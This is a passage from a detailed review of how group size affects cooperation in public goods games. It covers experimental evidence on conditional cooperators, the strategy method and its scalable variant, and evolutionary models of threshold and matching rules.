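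### Concern for what the others gain

A player who cares about the others' total earnings has more reason to give in a large group with a constant MPCR. Suppose this player values a unit earned by anyone else at w units of their own. Giving is worthwhile if

w × MPCR × (n − 1) > 1 − MPCR

With an MPCR of 0.4, w has to be above 0.5 in a group of four, 0.21 in a group of eight and 0.04 in a group of forty. If the multiplier stays at 1.6 instead, the threshold rises from 0.5 in a group of four to 0.57 in a group of eight and 0.62 in a group of forty. Larger groups should therefore give more when the MPCR is fixed and somewhat less when the multiplier is fixed, which matches the direction of most of the results.

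This kind of generosity does not explain the result in the prisoner's dilemma, where the total gain to others was the same at both group sizes. Barcelo and Capraro show that a well-known model of aversion to unequal payoffs correctly predicts less cooperation in their larger prisoner's dilemma but wrongly predicts no change in the public goods game. A model that includes both generosity and aversion to unequal payoffs can account for both results.

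Shank and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from simulations. They assumed that a third of players always defect and that the rest care about their own payoff, the average payoff of the others and equality. They tried 67 combinations of weights on these motives, and only one (0.2, 0.5 and 0.3) reproduced the pattern in their data. Because they tested so many combinations against six averages, the match shows only that these motives could have produced the results.

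In a 2018 working paper, Weimann and colleagues proposed that contributions depend on how obvious the advantages of mutual cooperation are, and reported support from a further series of experiments. This would help to explain why people in groups of 100 give anything at an MPCR of 0.02. A giver loses 98 per cent of the value of each token contributed, but everyone doubles their money if they all give everything.

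### Influence over the others

A member of a large group has less influence over what the others see. An extra token from one player raises the average that each of the others observes by a third of a token in a group of four, but by only a thirty-ninth in a group of forty. Someone who gives to encourage others should therefore give less in a large group.

Godara and Herminghaus (2023), in *Bounded learning and planning in public goods games*, simulated players who plan ahead and learn from experience how far their own contributions affect those of others. With the MPCR constant at 0.4, contributions were highest in groups of intermediate size, because the joint gain grew with group size but was outweighed in larger groups by each player's loss of influence. With a constant multiplier, the joint gain did not grow, and contributions fell steadily with group size. When players could not revise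 their initial belief about their influence, contributions rose with group size. Individual groups varied widely around these averages.

Isaac and colleagues observed that contributions fell more slowly in games with more rounds still to play, which also fits a wish to influence others. In one set of games, contributions in groups of ten took 40 rounds to fall from 57.5 to 6.8 per cent, and in a 60-round game they were still 19 per cent in the last round. But a wish to influence others cannot explain any difference between one-shot games, because nobody can respond in them.

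### The bad apple account

Gerald Marwell and David Schmitt suggested in 1972 that many people cooperate only as long as everyone else does, so one free rider, or "bad apple", can ruin a group's cooperation. If each person is equally likely to be a free rider, a larger group is more likely to contain at least one.

Suppose a quarter of people are free riders and groups form at random. The chance that a group of n contains no free riders is 0.75ⁿ. If everyone else cooperates only when the whole group does, cooperation lasts in the same share of groups. That share falls from about 0.56 in pairs to 0.32 in groups of four and 0.10 in groups of eight.

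Cooperation is less fragile when players gradually match the others' average. In the earlier example of three exact matchers and one free rider, the matchers' contributions were multiplied by two thirds every round. In a group of forty with ten free riders, each matcher sees 29 other matchers among 39 people, so the factor is 0.74. Contributions therefore fall slightly more slowly in larger groups with the same share of free riders, because each matcher responds only to the others, and leaving out one matcher lowers the share of matchers more in a small group.

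This comparison ignores chance differences in the number of free riders per group. Nearly a third of randomly formed groups of four contain no free rider and keep up their contributions indefinitely, while almost every group of forty contains at least one, so its contributions decline. The last row of the table averages over all possible groups, assuming that everyone who is not a free rider matches the others' expected contributions exactly and expects them to repeat their last contribution.

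| Number of players | 2 | 4 | 8 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a group without a free rider | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.00001 |
| Factor per round if exactly a quarter free ride | – | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| A matcher's average contribution in round 10, as a share of round 1 | 75% | 43% | 23% | 10% |

The bad apple account can also work with gradual matchers, but only because small groups differ so much from one another. It therefore depends on groups keeping the same members, since reshuffling would eventually expose everybody to free riders. Keser and van Winden's fixed groups did vary greatly in how much they gave. The account also assumes that free riders are at least as common in large groups as in small ones, which fits what Gächter and Marino Fages found.

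The Nottingham games with the high MPCR largely match this account's predictions: contributions started out equal and declined faster in larger groups. The account explains the low-MPCR games less well. There, Nosenzo and colleagues found that larger groups began with higher contributions and did not decline significantly faster. They conclude that group size has both a positive and a negative effect on cooperation, and that the negative effect appears when cooperation is high enough to fall.

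### What a fixed aspiration implies

Satisficing players respond to group size in yet another way, because the number of members affects how easily they reach their aspiration level. What follows is a derivation from the Bush-Mosteller rule, not an experimental result. Suppose each player has one token and an aspiration level A. A player who gives a, while the others give m on average, earns

payoff = 1 − a + MPCR × [a + (n − 1) × m]

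The player is satisfied if this is at least A, which means that the others must give at least

m = [A − 1 + (1 − MPCR) × a] / [MPCR × (n − 1)]

The table shows this threshold for a player who gives the whole token.

| | 4 players | 8 players | 40 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspiration 1, multiplier constant at 1.6 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Aspiration 1, MPCR constant at 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
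| Aspiration 0.9, multiplier constant at 1.6 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Aspiration 0.9, MPCR constant at 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

A full contributor in a large group is satisfied even if hardly anyone else contributes when the MPCR is held constant, but becomes somewhat harder to satisfy as the group grows if the multiplier is held constant instead.

When A is 1, the threshold equals the smallest w at which a generous player would give. Isaac and colleagues used the same formula for a third purpose, to calculate how much the others must give for a contributor to do as well as if nobody had contributed. Generous players, satisficing players and selfish players who hope to start mutual cooperation should therefore all respond to group size in the same direction. An experimenter cannot identify which type is playing from average contributions alone.

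The threshold fits several results. In the experiment by Shank and colleagues, it was above 0.5 in the three conditions where players contributed 16 to 35 per cent of the time, and at most 0.25 in the three where they contributed about 60 per cent. Isaac and colleagues tested groups of 40 with an MPCR of 0.03, which raises the threshold to 0.83, close to the 0.78 for groups of four with an MPCR of 0.3. Contributions in these groups of 40 fell to the low levels usual in those groups of four.

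But the Nottingham results contain a clear exception. The threshold is exactly one third for pairs with an MPCR of 0.75 and for groups of eight with an MPCR of 0.3, yet the pairs gave 72 per cent and the groups of eight 23 per cent. At the high MPCR, contributions fell from pairs to groups of eight, even though the threshold fell from 0.33 to 0.05. A fixed aspiration of 1 cannot explain this without some other factor, such as the direct cost of giving or the greater risk of meeting a free rider.

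An easily satisfied group would not necessarily become generous either, because its low contributors are satisfied too. The earlier worked example used an aspiration of 0.9, a sensitivity of 0.4 and a cooperation threshold of 0.4. With these settings, if the others in a group of four give half their tokens on average, a player with an expected contribution of 0.6 who gives that amount moves up to an expected contribution of 0.65, while one with an expected contribution of 0.2 who gives 0.1 moves down to 0.15. In a group of forty with the same MPCR and the same average contribution from others, payoffs are so high that these players' expected contributions jump almost to 1 and 0, respectively, after one round. Unless sensitivity falls as the stakes rise, satisficing therefore predicts that large groups quickly split into people who give everything and people who give nothing.

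Isaac and colleagues saw a similar split by the last round in groups of 100, when nearly 40 per cent of students gave nothing and another 15 to 20 per cent gave everything. But the split took far longer than one round to develop, and most of the zeros could have come from students who had not logged on.

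## Whether people cooperate more conditionally in larger groups

Average contributions alone cannot show why people give more or less in a larger group. People's schedules may have changed, or they may expect others to give a different amount. Suppose someone gives 6 tokens in a small group and 8 in a large one. If this person always matches the average they expect others to give, they must expect an average 2 tokens higher in the large group. If they expect an average of 8 tokens in both groups, they must have a different schedule for each.

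People would cooperate more conditionally in larger groups if more of them were conditional cooperators, or if their schedules rose more steeply with others' contributions. Someone whose schedule is 2 tokens higher in every row contributes more, but not more conditionally.

### The same people in groups of two, four and eight

In *Conditional cooperation and group size*, Li and Noussair (2023) had 66 University of Arizona undergraduates fill in contribution tables for groups of two, four and eight. The students had 20 points in each game, and the MPCR was always 0.7. They faced the three sizes in different orders and learned no results until the end, so disappointment with earlier partners could not affect their answers. Three other students then looked at a graph of each completed table and judged which type it most resembled.

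| | Pairs | Groups of four | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 45% | 48% | 48% |
| Free riders | 26% | 18% | 17% |
| Hump-shaped contributors | 14% | 14% | 20% |
| Others | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Average unconditional contribution | 4.9 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Two thirds of the participants were the same type at all three group sizes. Of the 30 who cooperated conditionally in pairs, 26 also did so in groups of four and eight. When the others gave one point more, these 26 gave an average of 0.76 points more in pairs, 0.78 in groups of four and 0.80 in groups of eight.

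Unconditional contributions, by contrast, were nearly 50 per cent higher in groups of eight than in pairs. Li and Noussair infer that conditional cooperators expected less from a single partner than from the members of a larger group. For example, someone who always gives 78 per cent of what they expect from others would give 4.9 points if they expected 6.3, and 7.2 points if they expected 9.2. The lower expectations in pairs were justified, since people did give less there.

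### How far the inference can be trusted

Li and Noussair did not ask participants what they expected. They inferred it by assuming that people follow their own schedules when they decide without information, which earlier experiments found to be only partly true. The average unconditional contributions also include everyone, not just conditional cooperators. There were five fewer free riders in groups of four than in pairs. If those five people gave 8 points instead of nothing, that would account for 0.6 points of the 1.9-point rise, and this part would come from a change in schedules, not in beliefs.

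Strategic giving is an unlikely explanation, because it should have raised contributions in pairs. Under the standard strategy method, a player's unconditional contribution in a pair counts only when the partner's contribution comes from their table. Contributing an extra point costs the player 0.3 points, but a typical conditional cooperator would respond by contributing 0.76 points more, which is worth 0.53 to the player. Even a selfish player who expected such a partner should therefore contribute. In a group of four, the one member whose contribution comes from a table would add only about 0.26 points, worth 0.18 to the player, so the player would lose points by contributing more.

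Generosity is harder to rule out, because a point given in a group of eight earns the other members seven times as much in total as a point given in a pair. But generous people should also have entered larger amounts in their tables for larger groups, whereas those who were conditional cooperators at every group size entered almost the same amounts for each.

The sample is too small to rule out a moderate change in the share of conditional cooperators. Five people cooperated conditionally in groups of eight but not in pairs, and three did the opposite. The true difference in the share could be anywhere from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 11. The comparison of slopes includes only people who were conditional cooperators at every group size, so it leaves out those whom group size affected most.

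Participants may also have repeated much the same answers in all three tables. Li and Noussair reply that the change in unconditional contributions shows that people noticed the group size. I agree, but people can notice the size and still fill in 21 rows out of habit.

### Why the standard table loses force

The standard strategy method has a further problem in large groups. It uses only one randomly chosen member's table, so each player's table counts with probability 1/n. In a group of 30, people can look generous in the table at almost no expected cost.

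Gächter and Marino Fages developed a version called the scalable strategy method, in which the table always counts with a probability of one half. The table below compares the two methods for a player who enters 5 tokens instead of zero in the row that matches the others' average. In their experiments, a token was worth 2 pence.

| Group size and MPCR | Cost if the table counts | Expected cost, standard method | Expected cost, scalable method |
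|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players, 0.4 | 3.0 tokens | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 9 players, 0.4 | 3.0 tokens | 0.33 | 1.50 |
| 30 players, 0.04 | 4.8 tokens | 0.16 | 2.40 |

With the standard method, the generous entry costs 2 pence on average in the group of three but about a third of a penny in the group of 30. If people entered more in larger groups, the lower cost might be the only reason.

The scalable method uses a separate random draw for each player to decide whether the player's table or unconditional contribution counts. If the table counts, the player gives the amount in it, and the others' unconditional contributions make up the rest of the pool. If the unconditional contribution counts, the amounts from the others' tables make up the rest.

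In an example from Gächter and Marino Fages, a conditional cooperator, a free rider and a hump-shaped contributor make unconditional contributions of 5, 0 and 4 tokens.

| Player | Unconditional contribution | Contribution from the table | Pool if the unconditional contribution counts | Pool if the table counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 5 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Free rider | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
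| Hump-shaped contributor | 4 | 2 | 6 | 7 |

The drawback is that the group no longer shares a single public good. In the same game, the three members might be paid from pools of 7, 9 and 6 tokens, and the free rider might receive a return on only 2 of the 5 tokens the conditional cooperator gives up. Gächter and Marino Fages accept this drawback because a selfish player still does best by entering zeros, and because it is the same at every group size.

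### Groups of three, nine and thirty

In their first study, Gächter and Marino Fages assigned 936 young adults in Britain to groups of three or nine, with an MPCR of 0.4 or 0.8 and one of the two strategy methods. Each person saw only one group size, so nobody could copy their answers from one size to the other. After completing the table, participants played a one-shot game with the same group size and MPCR, in which they also stated their expectations.

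The second study had 1,200 participants, in groups of three or 30. An MPCR of 0.8 in a group of 30 would have required a multiplier of 24. Gächter and Marino Fages therefore used the same multipliers, 1.2 and 2.4, for both group sizes and let the MPCR fall to 0.04 or 0.08 in the large groups.

The schedules hardly changed with group size in either study. In the first study, 80.9 per cent of participants were conditional cooperators, and the shares of the types were similar in all eight combinations of group size, return and method. Someone who perfectly matched the others' contributions would average 5 tokens across the 11 table entries. Participants averaged between 3.7 and 4.5 tokens in every condition of both studies. The larger group's average was higher in three of the eight comparisons and lower in five, always by less than half a token.

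Free riders became more common with group size in the low-return games that used the scalable method. In the first study, their number rose from 3 out of 117 in groups of three to 10 out of 117 in groups of nine. In the second, it rose from 3 out of 150 in groups of three to 10 out of 150 in groups of 30. Chance alone would rarely produce both increases, but they are the two that stand out among eight comparisons, and the numbers are small. The share of conditional cooperators in these games also fell slightly, from 83.8 to 77.8 per cent in the first study and from 82.7 to 78.7 per cent in the second.

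The next table shows what participants expected and gave in the ordinary games, out of 10 tokens. The averages follow from the published regression estimates.

| Group size and MPCR | Multiplier | Expected from others | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study: 3 players, 0.4 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| First study: 9 players, 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| First study: 3 players, 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
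| First study: 9 players, 0.8 | 7.2 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Second study: 3 players, 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Second study: 30 players, 0.04 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Second study: 3 players, 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Second study: 30 players, 0.08 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Gächter and Marino Fages found no statistically significant main effect of group size on beliefs or contributions. At the higher multiplier in the second study, however, people in groups of 30 gave about 0.6 tokens less than people in groups of three, and expected others to give about 0.6 tokens less. The published estimates imply that this gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The marginal per capita return was one-tenth as large in the groups of 30, which could explain the gap.

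A higher return raised both beliefs and contributions. Gächter and Marino Fages attribute the rise in contributions mainly to beliefs, because the schedules changed little. This may overstate the role of beliefs. In groups of three in the first study, doubling the MPCR raised what people expected others to give by 0.6 tokens, but raised what they gave themselves by 1.0. People who exactly matched their expectations would have given only 0.6 tokens more. The remaining 0.4 could be chance, or people may have cared directly about how much good each token did.

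One result suggests that cooperation is more conditional in larger groups. In the first study's games with the scalable method, contributions rose more steeply with beliefs about others' contributions in groups of nine than in groups of three, after controlling for what the schedules predicted. The estimates imply that someone who expected 2 tokens from the others would give 0.3 tokens less in the larger group, while someone who expected 8 would give 1.2 tokens more. But the difference was much smaller with the standard method and not statistically significant in the second study, so it should be tested in another experiment before it is treated as established.

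### Whether the weaker incentives mattered

If people answer the standard table carelessly in large groups, their answers should predict their contributions poorly. In groups of nine, schedules, beliefs and the level of return together accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in contributions with the scalable method and 45 per cent with the standard one. In groups of 30, where the standard table was almost hypothetical, they accounted for 43 per cent with the scalable method and 57 per cent with the standard one. Gächter and Marino Fages conclude that the standard table's weaker incentives matter little in practice.

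The second study's comparison of the two methods is less reliable because participants were assigned to them at different times. An earlier version of the paper, *Using the Strategy Method and Beliefs to Explain Group Size* (Gächter and Marino Fages, 2023), reported only the 600 participants who used the scalable method. They took part in June 2021, and the 600 who used the standard method followed in February 2023. Students made up 71 per cent of the earlier participants and 58 per cent of the later ones. The comparisons of group size within each method do not have this problem.

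### How the two studies fit together

The studies largely agree where their group sizes overlap. Li and Noussair found almost the same schedules in groups of four and eight, and unconditional contributions differed by only 0.4 points out of 20. Gächter and Marino Fages found similar schedules and contributions in groups of three and nine. The notable difference in Arizona was between pairs and larger groups, and the British studies included no pairs.

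Wu and colleagues also measured expectations with a constant MPCR. Their participants expected the others to give 11.5 of 20 tokens in groups of four, 11.0 in groups of 20 and 11.1 in groups of 40. Neither this study nor the first British one found evidence that people grow more optimistic as a group expands beyond a few members.

People may have expected less in pairs because they could gain less by cooperating. With an MPCR of 0.7, the multiplier is 1.4 in a pair, 2.8 in a group of four and 5.6 in a group of eight. Weimann and colleagues measure how obvious the advantages of cooperation are by subtracting 1/n from the MPCR. This gives 0.20, 0.45 and 0.58 for the Arizona games, and contributions rose in the same order. The measure works less well in the second British study. It is 0.07 for groups of three (MPCR 0.4) and 0.05 for groups of 30 (MPCR 0.08), but the groups of 30 gave slightly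 more.

Pairs do not always have low expectations either. In the Nottingham experiment with an MPCR of 0.75, pairs started at about the same high level as groups of four and eight. Those pairs were going to play ten rounds together, which gave them a reason to start high that the Arizona students lacked.

The difference between 48 and 81 per cent conditional cooperators is weak evidence about the effect of group size, because the Arizona figure comes from students' judgements of graphs and the British one from Thöni and Volk's rules, and the share varies a good deal between samples anyway. The British sample is far larger, but it does not rule out a modest effect of group size on contributions. At an MPCR of 0.4, people in groups of nine gave 2.7 per cent of the endowment more than people in groups of three, and the true difference could be as large as about 8.5 per cent. In Arizona, contributions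 rose by 9.5 per cent of the endowment from pairs to groups of four.

The second British study repeated the first study's groups of three and found similar results, but the same researchers ran both. Diego Raul Marino Fages's author page on RePEc, a database of economics research, still listed the work only as a discussion paper in 2026. It lists two later papers as citing the work, but both are about two-person dilemmas, so neither repeats the comparison of group sizes.

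### What an average means in a pair and in a group of thirty

Both studies rely on the average contribution of the others, which gives players less information about individual contributions in larger groups. In a pair, an average of 5 tokens is what the partner gave, while in a group of 30 the same average can come from very unequal contributions. If one of the 29 others gives nothing instead of 10 tokens, the average may not change at all once it is rounded to a whole number. Also, only players in a pair can give less to a free rider without giving less to anyone else, which should matter to people who want to repay kindness or punish its absence.

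People respond to the individual contributions behind an average when they can see them. Van den Berg, Molleman and colleagues (2015), in *Human cooperation in groups*, asked 240 people in the Netherlands, mostly students, how much of 20 points they would give in response to particular combinations of three contributions by others. The analysis left out 22 people who gave the same amount whatever the others did.

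| Contributions of the other three | Average response | Share who gave nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 10 | 4.3 | 42% |
| 0, 0, 20 | 3.7 | 53% |
| 10, 10, 10 | 7.7 | 15% |
| 0, 10, 20 | 6.9 | 30% |
| 10, 10, 20 | 9.4 | 14% |
| 0, 20, 20 | 8.3 | 32% |

On average, participants gave less when contributions were more unequal, as in the Chinese experiment by Wang and colleagues. About 40 per cent of participants responded this way, while 25 per cent gave more. In ten earlier rounds of an ordinary game, those who gave more in response to inequality had contributed 72 per cent more than those who gave less.

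Hartig, Irlenbusch and Kölle (2015) found in *Conditioning on what?* that people gave more when they saw each contribution than when they saw only the average, especially if the contributions were similar. Most conditional cooperators mainly followed the average, but more people followed a low contributor's bad example than a high contributor's good one.

The schedules in the British studies do not show which individual contributions participants imagined making up each average. In an experiment by Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman, which Gächter and Marino Fages cite, people expected a larger share of free riders in larger groups, although the actual share stayed the same. If participants in groups of 30 imagined more unequal contributions, many would have entered a lower contribution for the same average. This reduction might be hard to detect, because even when the Dutch participants could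 see the inequality, it lowered their average response by only 3 to 6 per cent of the endowment, about as much as the largest differences between group sizes in Britain.

Players with one partner and players with seven thus respond in roughly the same way to an average of 5 tokens, as do players with two and with 29 others, though the average gives them different information about individual contributions. Li and Noussair suggest letting players respond to the lowest, highest or median contribution instead, which would show more directly what players care about. The form of the information may matter less in far larger groups. *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* (Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues, 2019) found that players gave about the same on average whether they saw the mean contribution or the whole distribution.

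## How conditional cooperation evolves in small and large groups

Matching others' contributions costs people money in the laboratory. Researchers use evolutionary models to study whether this habit could spread and last. In these models, each person follows a rule, and rules that earn more become more common, either because successful people have more children or because others copy them.

### Threshold rules

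Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied a simple conditional rule in 1988. Players choose between contributing and not contributing in each round. Conditional cooperators contribute in the first round, and continue as long as at least a set number of members contributed in the round before. Everybody else is a free rider. Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, set out the payoffs. Suppose a contribution costs c and produces b for the group, and the game lasts T rounds. In a group of n with k conditional cooperators and a threshold of Θ, each conditional cooperator earns

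kb/n − c if k is below Θ

T × (kb/n − c) if k is at least Θ

A free rider in this group receives the same benefits without paying c.

A lone conditional cooperator among free riders contributes in the first round, sees that too few others have contributed, and stops. This leaves it with a small loss that it never recovers. If groups form at random, conditional cooperation therefore cannot spread while it is rare.

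For the strictest rule, which requires everyone to contribute, it is easy to work out how common it must be. Let a contribution cost 1, let the game last ten rounds, and let p be the share of the population that follows the rule. Compared with a free rider, a follower loses 1 − MPCR in the first round. In each of the other nine rounds, a follower gains the multiplier minus 1, but only if all the other members follow the rule too. Following it therefore pays if

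p^(n−1) × 9 × (multiplier − 1) > 1 − MPCR

With a multiplier of 1.6, p has to be above 48 per cent in groups of four and above 96 per cent in groups of forty.

A lower threshold is easier to reach, but it lets free riders enjoy the public good without ending it, as long as enough others contribute. According to Boyd and colleagues, populations with tolerant rules settle at a mixture in which most people contribute nothing. They compare this to public radio in the United States, which a small share of listeners pay for.

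Rare cooperators can also get started if they tend to meet one another, as they would if they had inherited the rule from the same ancestors and still lived together. *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups* (Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente, 2014) gives an approximation for the relatedness R that a rare rule needs when groups are large and games are long:

R ≈ −ln(1 − θ) / [ln((T − 1) × G / L) − ln(1 − θ)]

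Here the threshold θ is the share of the group that must contribute, G is a contributor's net gain per round when exactly that share contributes, and L is what a lone contributor loses. With a multiplier of 5 and 101 rounds, a threshold of 40 per cent requires a relatedness of about 0.10, slightly less than that of first cousins, and a threshold of 80 per cent requires about 0.22, nearly that of half-siblings.

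Group size does not appear in this formula. Boyd and colleagues argue that earlier models, including the one from 1988, exaggerated the disadvantage of large groups by treating each member's relatedness to the others as independent. If two members share a rule by descent, the rest are more likely to have it too, so cooperators cluster more than those models assumed.

Boyd and colleagues' calculations for hunter-gatherers nevertheless suggest that conditional cooperation evolves only under limited conditions. In groups of ten with a threshold of three, a modest number of rounds was enough unless relatedness was very low. With a multiplier of 2, however, no number of rounds was enough, because three contributors among ten get back only 0.6 for each unit they give. In groups of forty with a threshold of ten, the rule needed a very large number of rounds when relatedness was low. These results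 are a best case for conditional cooperation, because the model lets successful groups grow without their members competing for space. They conclude that punishment explains widespread cooperation in large groups better than conditional cooperation does.

### Contributions that vary by degree

Players with a threshold give everything or nothing, whereas most people in experiments give intermediate amounts. Takezawa and Price (2010), in *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"*, let players adjust their contributions gradually. This greatly enlarged the rule's basin of attraction, the range of starting mixtures from which it takes over. The basin also grew with the MPCR. In the abstract of a talk with the same title, Takezawa reported that the larger basin made cooperation more likely to evolve even in randomly formed groups of more than 100. But gradual reciprocators could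 realistically invade a population of free riders only if the MPCR was close to its maximum.

A simplified case shows why the MPCR matters so much. Suppose that matchers give everything in the first round and then give whatever the others gave on average. If some members are free riders, the matchers' contributions fade slowly instead of stopping at once. This preserves some cooperation among the matchers, but it also gives the free riders more to live on. In a long game, a player earns more by matching than by free riding if the number of other matchers in the group is above

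(1 − MPCR) × n

With an MPCR of 0.4, 60 per cent of the group must be matchers, whatever the group's size. With a multiplier of 1.6, the number of matchers needed in a group of n is n − 1.6, so all the other members have to be matchers. If the MPCR is close to 1, very few matchers are needed, which fits the narrow range that Takezawa and Price found.

The next table compares matching with the strict threshold rule in a ten-round game with randomly formed groups. It shows the share of the population that must follow each rule before its followers earn more than free riders. These figures illustrate the argument and do not come from Takezawa and Price.

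| | 4 players | 8 players | 40 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule, multiplier constant at 1.6 | 48% | 76% | 96% |
| Strict rule, MPCR constant at 0.4 | 48% | 61% | 87% |
| Matching, multiplier constant at 1.6 | 59% | Never | Never |
| Matching, MPCR constant at 0.4 | 59% | 58% | 60% |

"Never" means that a free rider earns more even if everyone else matches. In a large group, matchers react so weakly to one free rider that free riding remains profitable over ten rounds. This weak reaction hardly matters if the MPCR is constant, because each matcher then adds so much to the group's earnings.

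### Cautious players on a grid

Rare cooperators can also find one another by staying in one place. *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2012) models players on a square grid. Each player forms a group of five with its four neighbours and also belongs to each neighbour's group. Conditional cooperators contribute to a group only if a minimum number of the other members, from zero to four, are willing to cooperate. Anyone who isn't a free rider counts as willing.

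To update the strategies, the simulation repeatedly picks a player and one of its neighbours at random. The neighbour adopts the player's strategy with a probability of

1 / (1 + exp[(neighbour's payoff − player's payoff) / 0.5])

If the player has earned 1 more than the neighbour, this is about 88 per cent.

When the population contained only free riders and players who always contribute, the contributors died out unless the multiplier was above about 3.75. When it also contained players who contribute only if all four others in their group are willing to, the free riders disappeared even with a multiplier barely above 1. These cautious players contribute nothing in any group that contains a free rider, so a free rider on the edge of their territory gains nothing from them. Cautious players further inside the territory contribute and prosper. Their territory therefore expands until the free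 riders survive only in isolated pockets and then die out. Szolnoki and Perc roughly calculate that each type needs a multiplier of 5 minus the number of willing others it requires.

Cautious players have an advantage over Boyd and Richerson's conditional cooperators because they know who is willing to cooperate before they contribute. They don't have to contribute in a first round to find out. People in an anonymous public goods game don't have this information, and would-be free riders have good reason to appear willing.

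Szolnoki and Perc report that their result holds for other group sizes and other kinds of grid, but not for populations in which everyone mixes. If 90 per cent of players are willing and groups form at random, a cautious player finds all the others willing about 66 per cent of the time in a group of five, but less than 2 per cent of the time in a group of forty. On a grid, willing players gather in clusters, so a cautious player among them is much more likely to find all the others willing.

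Guttman (2013), in *On the evolution of conditional cooperation*, also found that group size makes no difference, even though his groups form at random. People in his model inherit a preference for matching others' contributions at a certain rate. The only stable rate is one for one, which leads to an efficient supply of the public good in groups of any size. But the players have complete information, so they know one another's preferences and don't face the uncertainty that makes large groups difficult for a conditional cooperator.

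### Groups that compete

*Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* (Zhang and Perc, 2016) models a population of 400 people in groups of 20. Players know only their group's average contribution and can give any part of their endowment. A strategy specifies whether a player gives nothing, half or all of their endowment when the average is zero, half or all of it, with straight lines giving the contributions between these three points. This makes 27 strategies, including the following:

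| Average contribution | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free rider | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Perfect matcher | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| The most successful strategy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Within each group, higher-earning strategies spread. Groups also sometimes come into conflict, which favours those that contribute more. Some people move between groups, and random mutation keeps bringing back strategies that have died out.

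When the population began as a random mixture of strategies, average contributions fell from 50 per cent to below 10 per cent within 20 generations, as free riders and very cautious strategies spread. Contributions then rose to about 80 per cent, and about 90 per cent of the population eventually followed the strategy in the last row. The same strategy took over when everyone began as a free rider. When Zhang and Perc allowed only unconditional strategies, contributions stayed near zero.

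Followers of the successful strategy give nothing until the average contribution is above half, so free riders in their group gain little. A group made up entirely of these followers, however, can contribute everything and win conflicts. Perfect matchers can do that too, but they also respond to mutants who give when nobody else does. These mutants lead the matchers to contribute, and free riders then exploit those contributions.

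Real conditional cooperators do not behave much like the winning strategy. When the others gave half of their endowment in the Zurich experiment, participants other than free riders gave about a third of theirs on average, whereas the winning strategy gives nothing. The winning strategy is also fragile if its followers respond to the previous round. A group whose average contribution slipped to 90 per cent of the endowment would give 80 per cent in the next round, then 60, then 20, then nothing. The model gives a reason for people to be wary of low contributions, but it does not explain the particular schedules that they fill in.

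Cooperation was lower when groups were larger and when more people moved between them. Both conditions made the groups more alike, and conflict between groups can favour cooperation only if some groups contribute more than others.

### Imperfect followers with different thresholds

Conditional cooperation can also last without a grid or competing groups if people do not follow their own rules too closely. Battu, Pammi and Srinivasan (2018), in *Evolution of Cooperation with Heterogeneous Conditional Cooperators*, simulated 100 people who meet in random pairs. One of each pair can pay 0.1 to give the other 1. People decide whether to give by applying the noisy threshold rule that Battu and Rahwan later combined with altruists to the number of donations in the previous generation. They copy the thresholds of more successful people much as in that later model, except that one in ten gets a random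 threshold.

With moderate noise in both donating and copying, more than 90 per cent of decisions were donations. Donations fell to zero when people followed their thresholds exactly or almost always copied the more successful person. People who follow their thresholds exactly cannot restart cooperation once it has collapsed, but those who follow them imperfectly sometimes donate when too few others have, which raises donations above other people's thresholds again. Differences between people help for a similar reason, since those with low thresholds respond first.

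The result depends on the starting conditions. Battu and colleagues drew the initial thresholds from 1 to 95. When they used the full range from 1 to 100, people with high thresholds took over and cooperation failed at every level of noise. A donation also created ten times as much as it cost, a far more generous return than in a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. The model therefore shows that noise can help, but not that it would usually be enough.

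Battu (2023), in *Co-evolution of conditional cooperation and social norm*, added a norm that evolves together with the thresholds. All 100 people play one public goods game with an endowment of 10 and a multiplier of 1.5. Each person has a threshold and a norm sensitivity, γ, between 0 and 1. Free riders suffer a psychological cost of

number of contributors × cost of contributing × γ

Each person compares their payoff, including this cost, with that of another person chosen at random. They copy the other person's threshold and norm sensitivity with a probability equal to the other person's share of the two combined payoffs. Both traits also mutate occasionally.

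High cooperation developed when contributing cost little and many people contributed at the start. Cooperation did not become established when few people contributed initially. With half of the population contributing at the start, the average threshold settled at 36 when the cost was 0.1 and at 56 when it was 0.5. Norm sensitivity averaged about 0.4 at the lower cost and 0.8 at the higher one, but greater sensitivity did not reliably increase cooperation.

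The norm in this model is strong. If 50 people contribute, a free rider whose sensitivity to the norm is 0.5 loses 25 times the cost of contributing and saves slightly less than that cost. People with no sensitivity still profit from free riding, but copying is so imprecise that this barely matters. If contributing costs 0.1, such a free rider earns about 1 per cent more than a contributor, who therefore copies the free rider with a probability of about 50.2 per cent. The model thus shows how cooperation can survive when norms are strong and the pressure to copy successful people is weak.

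Battu suggests that even high initial cooperation may not be enough in a larger population, because free riders would earn more there. But the simulations did not vary population size, and the formula for the psychological cost implies that free riding would be less attractive in a larger population. In a population of 1,000 with the same share of contributors, the cost would be ten times as high, while the saving from free riding would hardly change. A model in which guilt depends on the share of contributors, like Spichtig and Traxler's, avoids this problem.

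### Why larger groups can do worse

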